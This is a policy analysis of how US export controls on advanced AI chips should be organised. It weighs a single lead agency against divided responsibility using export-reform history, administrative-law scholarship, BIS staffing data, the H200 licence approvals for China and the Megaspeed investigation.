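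The plan had four aims. The administration could pursue much of the plan by executive action but needed Congress to complete it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2019) describes the progress made on each part.

| Aim | Position in 2010 | Changes by executive action | What stayed divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control list | State listed weapons, Commerce listed dual-use goods | Officials rewrote State's list and moved less sensitive items to Commerce's | Both lists |
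| One licensing agency | State, Commerce and Treasury issued licences | Officials harmonised some definitions and licensing rules | All three licensing offices |
| One information system | Separate systems, some of them on paper | State, Commerce and Defense began using a Defense database | Exporters' filing systems |
| One body coordinating enforcement | Several departments ran overlapping investigations | A coordination centre opened in the Department of Homeland Security in March 2012 | Investigators and their powers |

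Most of the effort went into revising the lists. A part's place on State's export control list often depended on whether its designer had meant it for military use, which is hard to prove. Officials tried to replace this test with measurable specifications, and by March 2019 they had moved items in 15 of the list's 21 categories to Commerce. The administration also combined several departments' lists of banned or suspect buyers into one screening list of more than 24,000 names, so exporters no longer had to search each list separately.

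Enforcement changed less. The new centre gave investigators a place to share information and settle conflicts, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2012) still listed five departments with primary responsibility for enforcement in the month the centre opened.

Some of the largest improvements came before any of this. The median time for a jurisdiction ruling fell from 118 days to 36 by July 2010, after State raised the number of staff on these cases from one to five and introduced an electronic form, and the National Security Council set up a way to resolve disputes. State also cut its average time for processing an arms licence from 43 days in 2006 to about 15 in September 2010, although it was receiving 20% more cases a year. Over the same period, its open cases fell from 10,000 to 3,500. GAO credits the improvements to changes in staffing and procedure. Much of the delay that advocates blamed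 on divided agencies could therefore be fixed without merging them, though faster rulings did not remove the overlap between the two lists.

The 2010 evidence also applies only partly to AI chips. Exporters then often did not know which department controlled a product, but the seller of an H100 knows that BIS does, because the chip is on its list. The trouble in 2026 was over who sets the policy, which shared databases and clearer lists do little to resolve.

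### Why no single licensing agency followed

Creating the agency required an act of Congress, and the administration never sent Congress a detailed proposal. In April 2010 Gates expected the President to decide within weeks where to put the agency and hoped Congress would pass a law that year. At the end of June the National Security Advisor, James Jones, announced that it would be independent, with cabinet members as its board of directors. The Congressional Research Service expected the agency to take over the licensing work of BIS, State's arms office and Treasury's sanctions office, but found that the administration had concentrated on the control lists instead.

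The lists took far longer than planned. By November 2010 the task force had spent several months on them and had agreed on one category, tanks and military vehicles. It had not yet agreed on satellites and optical equipment, which State and Commerce had disputed for years.

Congress was also unconvinced. At a hearing in May 2011, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, doubted the need for "a costly and perhaps unaccountable new federal bureaucracy" (Liang 2011, *House Takes Up Export Reform Debate*). The committee's senior Democrat, Howard Berman, asked whether moving to one agency would remove the checks built into review by several departments. A commentary on JD Supra, a website for lawyers' articles, attributed the lack of progress on the last phase to the absence of consensus in Congress.

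The administration's early successes may have weakened its case for a new agency, because exporters had less reason to press Congress for one once they had a shorter weapons list and a common screening list. When Congress rewrote the dual-use export law in 2018, it left the State Department's arms licensing under a separate law.

Advocates can argue that Congress never tested the idea, so it has not rejected it on evidence. They can also cite GAO's finding that five of the six allied countries it studied had one agency in charge of licensing both arms and dual-use goods. That shows a single agency can work, though those countries did not face the difficulty of merging American departments.

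### Mistakes and capture

If one agency approves a faulty location check, the fault could end up in every chip it covers. If the agency also holds the location records and the signing keys, an intruder could get both in one attack. The agency could also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Its engineers would depend on Nvidia for much of what they knew about the chips, and other agencies might not have the staff to contradict them.

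Commerce's record shows how errors go unnoticed when one agency works largely alone. Companies can ask Commerce how its rules classify a product. It completed 12,457 of these requests in fiscal years 1998 to 2001 and referred only 40 to State and Defense. GAO identified another 253 that appeared to meet Commerce's criteria for referral. In some cases Commerce had classified products that belonged on State's list, including equipment for analysing missile test flights. Defense questioned that classification only because the company later applied to Commerce for export licences. Commerce disputed GAO's findings.

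Advocates fairly reply that these mistakes were about which department's list a product belonged on. One agency with a single list could not make that mistake, but it could still set the wrong level of control, and if it did not ask anyone else, the error might go unnoticed for years.

A lead agency can also be set up to hear other views. The board that Jones proposed would have included cabinet members from the existing departments. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told Berman's committee that each department would continue to raise its own concerns and that officials would concentrate on a smaller number of difficult cases. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, however, wants its agency to be "unencumbered by the interagency processes". This would speed up decisions but remove the safeguard the Obama administration offered its critics. The objection about mistakes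 and capture is therefore much stronger against the Commission's 2025 proposal than against the 2010 one.

### Separate laws and committees

A merged licensing agency would still draw its powers from separate laws. State licenses weapons under the Arms Export Control Act, BIS licenses dual-use goods under the 2018 law, and many of Treasury's sanctions depend on emergency powers. Under the arms law, the government must notify Congress 30 days before it licenses a commercial sale of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more to most countries. Congress can then pass a law to stop the sale. BIS's law requires no such notice for a $14 million order of AI servers. A merged agency would have to run both procedures until Congress rewrote the laws.

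Oversight in Congress is divided too. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee handles arms exports, while the Senate Banking Committee handles BIS, so the Banking chairman had to approve the chip package in December 2026. A full merger would probably require some committees to vote to give up part of their authority. If none did, the head of the new agency would answer to all of them. The 9/11 Commission complained in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

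Advocates reply that Congress can merge the laws along with the offices. The Obama plan included a single list in its final phase. Merging the laws answers the legal objection in principle, but makes the bill larger and gives more committees a reason to resist it.

### How long a merger takes

The Department of Homeland Security is the best-documented warning about the time involved. It began work in 2003 with 22 existing agencies, several of which already had serious management problems. GAO put the merger on its High-Risk List that year because a failure could have serious consequences for national security. Its auditors then followed the department's progress:

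- In 2007, GAO expected the integration to "likely span a number of years".
- In February 2008, the department still had no comprehensive strategy for the change, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security*.
- In 2013, it had fully or mostly completed 8 of 31 necessary improvements in management, partly completed 16 and started 7, as Government Executive (2013) reported. GAO narrowed its concern that year from the merger as a whole to the department's management.
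- In February 2017, it met three of GAO's five conditions for leaving the list and partly met the other two, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2017).
- In April 2019, it still had significant problems with financial reporting and major purchases, according to GAO's *High Risk* (2019).
- In September 2021, it still met only three of the five conditions, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2021).

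After ten years the department had largely finished about a quarter of the improvements, and after eighteen it was still on the list. These findings cover management tasks such as accounting, purchasing, computer systems and staffing. They do not show that border security or disaster relief got worse, or that 22 separate agencies would have done better.

A chip agency would also be far smaller. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission names four offices to merge and leaves room for others, so the merger should take less time than one of 22 agencies. But each of the four belongs to a different department, and the new agency would need its own budget, computer systems and security clearances while its staff continued to decide licences. The officials writing the first rule under the Chip Security Act could be moving to the new agency at the same time.

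Keeping agencies separate can also waste years. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, State and Defense took almost four years to agree on when exporters could use certain licence exemptions for Defense-certified programmes. An advocate of a single lead agency could reasonably accept a difficult transition to avoid repeated disputes of that length.

The Commission describes its proposed merger as "likely a multi-year process" and does not want chip enforcement to wait for it. It recommends that Congress direct BIS to use its existing powers to require tracking technology for controlled chips. It also wants an intelligence unit inside BIS, with analysts from the intelligence agencies, to help find smugglers.

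## What is the case for dividing responsibility?

A single agency can misjudge a buyer, neglect part of its work or grow too close to the companies it regulates, and other agencies may be unable to notice. Advocates of divided responsibility want a second agency to catch the mistake or press for the neglected work. Their arguments come from scholars of law and public administration, who were mostly writing about dams, forests and food rather than chips.

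### Duplicated work and divided work

Agencies divide work when each does a different job. For example, one might write the location standard, another test chips against it and a third hold the signing keys. If two departments review the same licence application, or two laboratories attack the same model of chip, they are duplicating work instead.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, object to calling all shared responsibility "redundant". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission come close to duplicating each other's work in enforcing competition law, although only Justice brings criminal cases. The work is more divided in food safety, which involves fifteen federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods, while the Agriculture Department covers meat, poultry and processed eggs.

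The two arrangements have opposite effects on reliability. Suppose a laboratory finds a certain flaw in a chip 95% of the time. If two laboratories examine the chip independently, both will miss the flaw in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. Now suppose a location check works only if four agencies each do a different job correctly, and each succeeds 95% of the time. The check then works in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases. One agency doing all four jobs equally well would also reach 81%, but dividing the jobs adds handovers between agencies, which can fail too.

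Dividing work therefore needs a different justification, such as specialist skill or the principle that nobody should judge their own case. Freeman and Rossi cite workplace safety, where one agency writes the standards and inspects employers, and a separate commission hears disputes. A similar split for chips would let a data centre contest a failed location check before a body other than BIS. The Chip Security Act does not provide for such a hearing, and hiring a second team of BIS inspectors would not give the data centre the same protection.

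### Two reviewers for one licence

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, borrowing the idea from engineering. A car with two separate brake circuits can still stop if one fails, so the whole system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Freeman and Rossi apply this reasoning to regulation. If the agency responsible for offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection of the rig may still reveal the danger.

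For chips, Landau's argument predicts that a second reviewer will catch some of the smugglers that the first one misses. But the result also depends on how the government combines the two answers. Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of bad applications and blocks 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent:

- If both must approve, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad applications pass, and 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of good ones are blocked.
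- If either may approve, 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% of bad applications pass, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of good ones are blocked.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 applications, of which 100 are bad. It also includes a panel of three equally good reviewers who decide by majority.

| Rule | Bad applications passed | Good applications blocked | Bad sales allowed, out of 100 | Good sales blocked, out of 900 |
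|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 19% | 4 | 171 |
| Either of two may approve | 36% | 1% | 36 | 9 |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% | 10 | 25 |

The approval rule matters as much as the number of agencies. If one reviewer wrongly approves 20 of every 100 bad sales, adding a second who errs independently at the same rate reduces that number to 4 when both must approve a sale, but raises it to 36 when either can approve it alone.

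Requiring both approvals stops 16 more bad sales than a single reviewer would, but it also blocks 81 more good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad sale does more than about five times (81 ÷ 16) as much harm as blocking a good one. An official who expects a diverted shipment to end up training weapons software will probably think the harm is far greater than that, while someone who thinks most diverted chips run shopping sites may not.

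The majority panel makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it needs three competent teams. American licensing partly resembles it, because departments that appeal far enough can force a majority vote. A rule requiring both reviewers to approve gives each a veto. In discussing shared jurisdiction, Gersen's *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014) uses the name "Mother-May-I," after the children's game in which players must ask permission before they move.

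### When both reviewers read the same file

These figures assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both rely entirely on the same intelligence report and it wrongly clears a buyer, both will approve the sale. If they always shared their mistakes in this way, 20% of bad applications would pass and 10% of good ones would be blocked under any of the two-reviewer rules, the same as with one reviewer.

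Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose a shared report misleads both reviewers about 10% of bad applications. In the other 90%, each makes independent mistakes at a rate of one in nine, which keeps each reviewer's overall error rate at 20%. If both must approve, the share of bad applications that pass is:

- 10% because of the shared report
- 90% × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1% because both happen to make a mistake
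- about 11.1% in total, compared with 4% if all their mistakes were independent.

A second reviewer is therefore more useful if it gathers its own evidence. If Commerce and Defense both read the same company records, both may miss that a Malaysian buyer is a shell company. If Commerce reads the records while Defense sends someone to visit the building, they are less likely to make the same mistake. Likewise, if two laboratories compare a chip's firmware with Nvidia's reference values, any error in those values will affect both tests.

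### When each agency leaves the work to the other

Landau's argument assumes that an agency works just as hard when another has the same task. Michael Ting's 2003 article, *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, drops that assumption. In his model, a "principal" such as Congress chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies choose how hard to work. An agency that cares about the result benefits from another agency's success, so it may work less and hope the other will do the job.

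An invented example shows how two agencies can do worse than one. For simplicity, suppose an agency is reviewing an application that is in fact bad. The agency values stopping a bad sale at 10 points and the effort of a thorough check at minus 5. A thorough check catches 80% of bad applications.

1. An agency working alone gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from a check that costs 5. It always checks, so 20% of bad applications pass.
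2. If a second agency is certain that the first will check, its own check would catch only 80% of the remaining 20%, or 16% of all bad applications. That gains 1.6 points for a cost of 5, so the second agency does nothing.
3. If neither knows what the other will do, each may check some applications and skip others. Neither has a reason to change its behaviour when both check about 47% of the time.
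4. Each agency then misses 62.5% of bad applications. Both miss 0.625 × 0.625 ≈ 39%, almost twice as many as one agency working alone.

This happens even though a refusal from either agency would stop the sale. Jason Marisam, a legal scholar whose work Freeman and Rossi cite, argues that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same power. The American licensing procedure allows abdication, because a department that stays silent counts as having no objection.

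Duplication can still help, and in Ting's model it helps Congress most when the agencies' preferences differ from its own. If one agency already wants what Congress wants, adding a second may only lead the first to put in less effort. Ting also finds that Congress may not need a second agency if it can take the job away from the first. For chips, this suggests that a second reviewer is most useful when Congress doubts the first one's motives as well as its competence.

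The free-riding problem is also smaller if each agency must record its own finding before it sees the other's. If a smuggling case was later discovered, Congress could compare the records to see which agency had investigated properly. Two testing teams could work this way fairly easily, since each could report the attacks it tried and the flaws it found.

### Competition between agencies

Gersen is more optimistic about shared authority in his earlier article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). Freeman and Rossi cite it for the argument that overlapping powers can produce useful competition. An agency that fears losing influence to a rival has a reason to develop expertise and act on problems the rival has ignored. Jurisdiction is "underlapping" when a problem falls into a gap between agencies' powers.

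Rented compute was such a gap until November 2026, when Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule on it. The competition argument predicts roughly this, but one case cannot confirm it. Competition can also make agencies act sooner without making them act well, and the rule's legal basis is still open to challenge.

Ting and Gersen disagree less than they seem to. Agencies have more reason to leave work to each other when they share the credit for success, and more reason to compete when each can claim its own results. If Commerce and Defense both reviewed every chip sale but published only a joint decision, neither would gain much from extra effort. Both would have more reason to make that effort if Congress saw each department's record separately.

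### The goals that an agency neglects

Even a hardworking agency can neglect part of its job. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) explains this with economic research on "principals" who delegate tasks to "agents". An agent with several goals will do too much of what the principal can easily measure and too little of what is hard to measure. The neglect is worst when work on the hard-to-measure goal makes the easily measured one harder to reach. This can happen without laziness, corruption or capture by industry, because even an agent that shares the principal's aims will respond to the measurements that decide its rewards.

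The US Forest Service is Biber's main example. It was supposed to protect wildlife as well as produce timber, but observers accused it of putting timber first. The condition of rare and secretive animals is hard to measure, and protecting their habitat can mean cutting fewer trees.

A chip licensing office has a similar problem. It can measure how many applications it decides on time and the value of the exports it approves, but nobody can measure how many chips its checks kept from smugglers. Careful checks also slow licensing, which makes the measurable results look worse. Biber's theory therefore predicts that a lead agency judged mainly on speed will neglect verification, even if Nvidia never lobbies it. An agency judged on seizures might instead impose needless costs on honest exporters.

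A single licensing agency could hire its own security specialists, but they might end up improving small details of chip sales that their superiors had already decided to approve. Many federal agencies similarly hired environmental specialists because of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Biber finds the results ambiguous. Several scholars praised the Army Corps of Engineers for changing how it made decisions, but specialists elsewhere sometimes had little influence over which projects went ahead. The law worked better when Congress, the courts or the public pressured the agency.

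Splitting the agency would give the neglected goal its own staff and leadership. But someone would still have to choose between a quick sale and a careful check, and could keep favouring the goal that is easier to measure.

### Agencies that put pressure on each other

Another option is to leave the decision with one agency and have a second push it to take the neglected goal seriously. DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, call this second agency a lobbyist. Their evidence comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower dams. The Commission was supposed to consider the environment but had long prioritised approving licences quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously.

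After the change, the Commission attached more environmental conditions to dam licences, according to Biber's account of the study. The increase correlated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. This is good evidence that advice can change decisions, but the statistical analysis left out the effect of lawsuits, which may explain part of the increase.

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require Commerce to consult State, Defense and Energy, which would put those departments in much the same position as the wildlife agencies. The dam study suggests that the departments' advice could lead to stricter location checks if they committed enough staff. Biber expects such advice to lose influence as the stakes rise for the agency making the decision. He also notes that agencies often avoid criticising each other openly. Defense might well object to a weak method in a small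 market but hesitate to fight Commerce over Nvidia's largest customers.

Biber contrasts the lobbyist with an agency that can act as a "regulator" of another agency. The White House budget office has had this role since the 1980s, when presidents began requiring it to review the costs and benefits of major rules. In August 1983 its officials could not name any rule that an agency had issued over their objections. Under President Clinton, almost half the rules it reviewed changed, including almost 90% of the environmental agency's rules between 1998 and 2000. This evidence shows that the office had influence, but not that it improved the rules, and critics accused it of favouring deregulation over efficiency. The office also needs the President's support to prevail over a determined agency.

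The Endangered Species Act also relies on the courts. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could threaten a protected species, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which was nearly finished and had cost more than $110 million. Congress later exempted the dam from the law. Most consultations led to much smaller changes to projects. Lawsuits over the northern spotted owl had more lasting effects than the Tellico case. Logging in national forests fell sharply, and the Forest Service spent more on wildlife research.

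A requirement to consult gives Defense less power over chips than a similar requirement gives wildlife officials, because courts would do much less to enforce it. Freeman and Rossi explain that wildlife officials' advice can work almost like a veto because a court may overturn a decision that ignores it. That threat is weak for BIS, whose export decisions are exempt from ordinary judicial review. If Commerce rejected Defense's advice on location checks, Defense would have to persuade the President or Congress to intervene.

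### Does division cause too much delay?

Coordination takes staff time, and a veto can require long negotiations. Freeman and Rossi accept this but argue that a fair comparison must include the cost of conflicts that agencies discover later. Suppose Commerce issued a location standard without asking Defense, and Defense found a year later that chip owners could easily defeat it. Manufacturers might then have to write new firmware for thousands of chips that they could have designed correctly. Coordinated rules can also save companies money by sparing them conflicting demands.

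This answer works better for standards and sales than for emergencies. A second review before a sale is easier to justify because a diverted chip may never be recovered, while a delayed sale can usually be completed later, though the seller may lose an impatient customer. In an emergency, such as when someone finds a way to copy a chip's private key, one agency could suspend trust in the affected keys immediately and let another review the decision afterwards.

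### Who takes the blame?

Shared authority can let everyone avoid responsibility. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes independent energy and commodity futures regulators fighting in federal court over which had jurisdiction. The audit office reviewed food safety in 2008 and found inconsistent oversight and poor coordination among the agencies.

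Congress may have its own reasons for dividing responsibility. According to Freeman and Rossi, members can claim credit for popular decisions and blame agencies they do not oversee when something goes wrong. Committees also compete to give new powers to the agencies they supervise. In other cases, lawmakers divide authority as a compromise. If some members want strict chip controls and others want more exports, both groups may accept giving a role to a strict agency and a lenient one, expecting a result in between. Many overlaps arise by accident as Congress passes one law after another. An existing overlap is therefore weak evidence that agencies should share a job.

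When agencies divide work, clear boundaries make it much easier to tell which one is responsible. In 2011 President Obama joked that the Interior Department managed salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Even that division leaves one department responsible for each fish at a time. Responsibility is harder to assign when agencies duplicate work, because two agencies that approved the same bad sale can each say they relied on the other. Written findings from each agency would help Congress decide which to blame.

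### Can companies choose the friendliest agency?

Companies can exploit divided authority if they need approval from only one of several agencies. In the licensing example, 36% of bad applications pass when either of two reviewers may approve. With three such reviewers, about 49% pass (1 − 0.8³). Freeman and Rossi point out that some companies may prefer fragmented regulation because they can play agencies off against each other. Gates also complained about this in export licensing in 2010.

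If both agencies must approve, a company gains nothing by choosing the friendlier one. Requiring both approvals also makes regulatory capture harder, because a chipmaker that wants a weak standard must win over two agencies, when it would need only one if either could approve the standard alone. But it also makes it easier for a competitor to keep a product off the market, since persuading one agency to refuse is enough.

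BIS is the only agency that issues licences for AI chip exports, so an American seller has little choice of regulator today. Data centres could still end up choosing their own auditors, because the June text of the Chip Security Act leaves open who performs on-site audits. If Commerce approved several private auditors and let each data centre choose and pay its own, a smuggler would look for the most lenient one. Commerce could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself.

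## Is the Commerce Department fit to lead?

Commerce is the obvious candidate to lead on AI chips because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has the legal powers and the licensing records. But BIS lacks the staff to test on-chip controls or inspect many chips abroad, and its independence is in doubt because the Commerce Secretary both promotes and polices American exports. The President made the most disputed recent decision, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and another department would probably have carried it out too.

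### What Commerce already has

BIS can attach conditions to export permissions under the 2018 export control law. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, argues that BIS could use this power to reward companies for building security functions into chips. His "High Security" certificate would work like this:

1. BIS publishes security goals, such as detecting a chip's move to a forbidden country.
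2. A chipmaker designs a function that meets them and pays for the tests.
3. BIS and other departments examine the evidence and certify that model of chip.
4. A buyer in a country with a high smuggling risk can import certified chips equal to 1,700 H100s a year without an individual licence, but only 200 if the chips are uncertified.

The limits in this plan refer to an exception in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS could use the same method elsewhere. BIS has set technical conditions before. In 2016 it exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. Burga notes that all the major American cloud companies now offer services that comply.

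The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also knows the buyers and sellers. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and answered 35,516 inquiries from exporters in the fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A new agency would need time to build that knowledge. If BIS needs help with measurement or testing, the Commerce Secretary could order it to work with NIST, which is in the same department.

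The enforcement record is harder to judge. BIS co-led the investigation behind the Super Micro indictment, which concerns $2.5 billion of servers. But its penalty and conviction totals are weak evidence of how well it keeps AI chips from forbidden buyers. BIS reports that penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, supplied $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. The 65 criminal convictions that BIS counts for the fiscal year include one for conspiring to distribute heroin and fentanyl, in a case about drones sent to Mexico.

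### Staff, inspectors and money

BIS head Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Its agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked Congress for a large budget increase, and Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* gives the overall figures.

| | Latest figure | Request for fiscal 2027 |
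|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million (2026) | $450 million |
| All positions | 585 (2024) | 1,077 |
| Enforcement positions | 299 (2026) | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 (2026) | 65 |

Congress seems willing to fund most of this request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, or 92% of it. But BIS's funding has been unpredictable. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) reports that the White House budget office blocked about $20 million in March 2025, which Senator Patty Murray said was more than a tenth of the bureau's budget.

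Most of the new money would pay for investigators, while the licensing staff has barely grown. GAO found in June 2025 that the division that reviews license applications had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to 174. More than half of the new positions at BIS over the period went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and its officials could not show GAO that anyone had used it after 2017.

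The number of applications has since fallen, and BIS says it took an average of 62 days to process one in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) nevertheless describes slower licensing and heavy staff turnover. The budget request may not help exporters much because, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, it doesn't mention reducing the licensing backlog.

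Inspectors carry out "end-use checks" to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Its own officers abroad did about 88% of all the checks. If there were 25 officers, they averaged about 65 checks each that year, and 65 officers working at that rate could complete about 4,200 a year.

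BIS does not separate checks on AI chips from those on other goods, and its report gives no total for chips exported, but the licences for China give some sense of the scale. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers. If all of them had shipped and BIS had used every post-shipment check on them, each check would have had to cover about 490 chips.

Location verification could help inspectors decide where to look, but if 1% of 100,000 monitored chips missed a check in a month, BIS would have to find out why 1,000 chips had not replied.

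The planned on-chip duties have no dedicated funding. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Chip Security Act would require ten more employees, whom Congress would have to fund separately. Kessler asked for 38 positions for engineers and technical experts to support enforcement, but his testimony requested nothing for laboratory tests of chips or for landmark servers. If the President signs the Act this December, BIS would have to write most of the first rule during fiscal 2027, so it would probably have to borrow engineers from enforcement or other agencies.

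Burga doubts that BIS could test on-chip mechanisms by itself, and suggests that it get technical help from the Defense Department and NIST and make chipmakers prove that their designs work. This would save public money, but BIS would still need engineers who could recognise a badly designed test, especially if the company that wants to sell the chip has paid for it.

### Promoting exports and policing them

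The Commerce Secretary oversees both BIS and the International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad. The Senate committee's bill would give the trade administration $590 million, partly for "promoting exports of United States firms". The trade administration can therefore count a large sale of AI servers as a success while BIS counts it as a risk.

The separation is also incomplete. Trade administration staff carry out some end-use checks on firearms for BIS, and GAO found that BIS had not given them guidance and could not be sure they were qualified or impartial. An official whose main job is to help exporters might hesitate to report a good customer. GAO's finding concerns firearms, but BIS would face the same problem if it used trade staff to inspect data centres.

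BIS does some export promotion itself. It helped negotiate AI partnerships that allow Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to invest in advanced American chips under security conditions. Its annual report lists the agreements as an achievement, alongside new restrictions and record penalties. BIS will now have to judge whether buyers are complying with agreements it wants to succeed, even if the conditions it negotiated are strict.

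A lead agency needs the trust of the agencies that advise it, and GAO's 2025 audit also raises doubts about whether BIS has that trust. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the departments had agreed on them. The officials discovered this only when they looked up old licences as precedents for new ones. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It said the conditions on three of these licences repeated promises the exporters had already made, and those on the other two concerned goods or uses outside the application.

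The other departments also had trouble seeing what BIS knew about a buyer, because BIS stores its reports on foreign buyers' reliability on a classified site that few Defense and Energy officials can open. Some officials said they had recommended refusing an application just to start the dispute procedure, where they would get more information. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included sharing the relevant information and consulting other agencies before changing those agencies' conditions.

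### The H200 approvals

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months. The administration argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). In January, BIS wrote the conditions, which limited sales volume, set rules for screening customers, and required independent testing in the United States to verify each product's performance and security (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

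Licensing records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 law to publish some of them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The records show that from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, companies asked to sell about 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved roughly a quarter.

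None of the approved chips had shipped by then. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each in August. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia has since said it no longer ships H200s to China and that its licences came with strict conditions. The approvals are therefore evidence of what BIS was willing to allow, but not of how much computing power China gained.

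The committee emphasised that BIS had approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Four of the buyers are on that list. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out that Tencent, with 150,000 approved chips, had been on it since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after the period that the records cover. BIS therefore knew the Pentagon's view of Tencent when it approved those sales, but it could not have considered the other three listings. Being on the list also does not in itself prevent a company from receiving American exports.

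Every application described the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. The companies rated the risk themselves, and sellers have an obvious reason to rate it low. The committee also alleged that some proposed intermediaries might be smuggling fronts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who questioned whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. The approvals alone don't show whether it did. The best evidence would be the reviewers' files, including the recommendations that Defense, Energy and State made on each buyer.

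BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German-language news report. If that is right, officials were stricter about Chinese companies' data centres in Southeast Asia than about some sales to China itself. This would fit a policy of opening the Chinese market better than general laxity.

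### The Megaspeed investigation

Commerce and Justice published a joint account of their investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, on 17 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* and the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* give the main events:

- In 2024 Commerce opened the investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
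- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed an executive.
- Justice later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce investigators in August 2025 to ask about the case, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. He wrote that Kessler had authorised him to contact them. The investigators refused to meet him, and Kessler then told them to continue and follow procedure strictly. Some officials worried that Commerce's contact with Nvidia could compromise the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and hand over the case.

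There is no evidence that Kessler told investigators to share information or change their findings. The order of events does not prove that Nvidia's email caused the transfer or that the company gained from it. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. Megaspeed denies illegal transfers and says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations. The investigation is still open.

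The New York Times reported that after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Malaysian subsidiary continued to receive large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia has argued that Commerce gave it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If so, Commerce should explain why it let a company under investigation keep receiving chips. Investigators might have wanted to trace the shipments, or licensing officials might not have known about the case.

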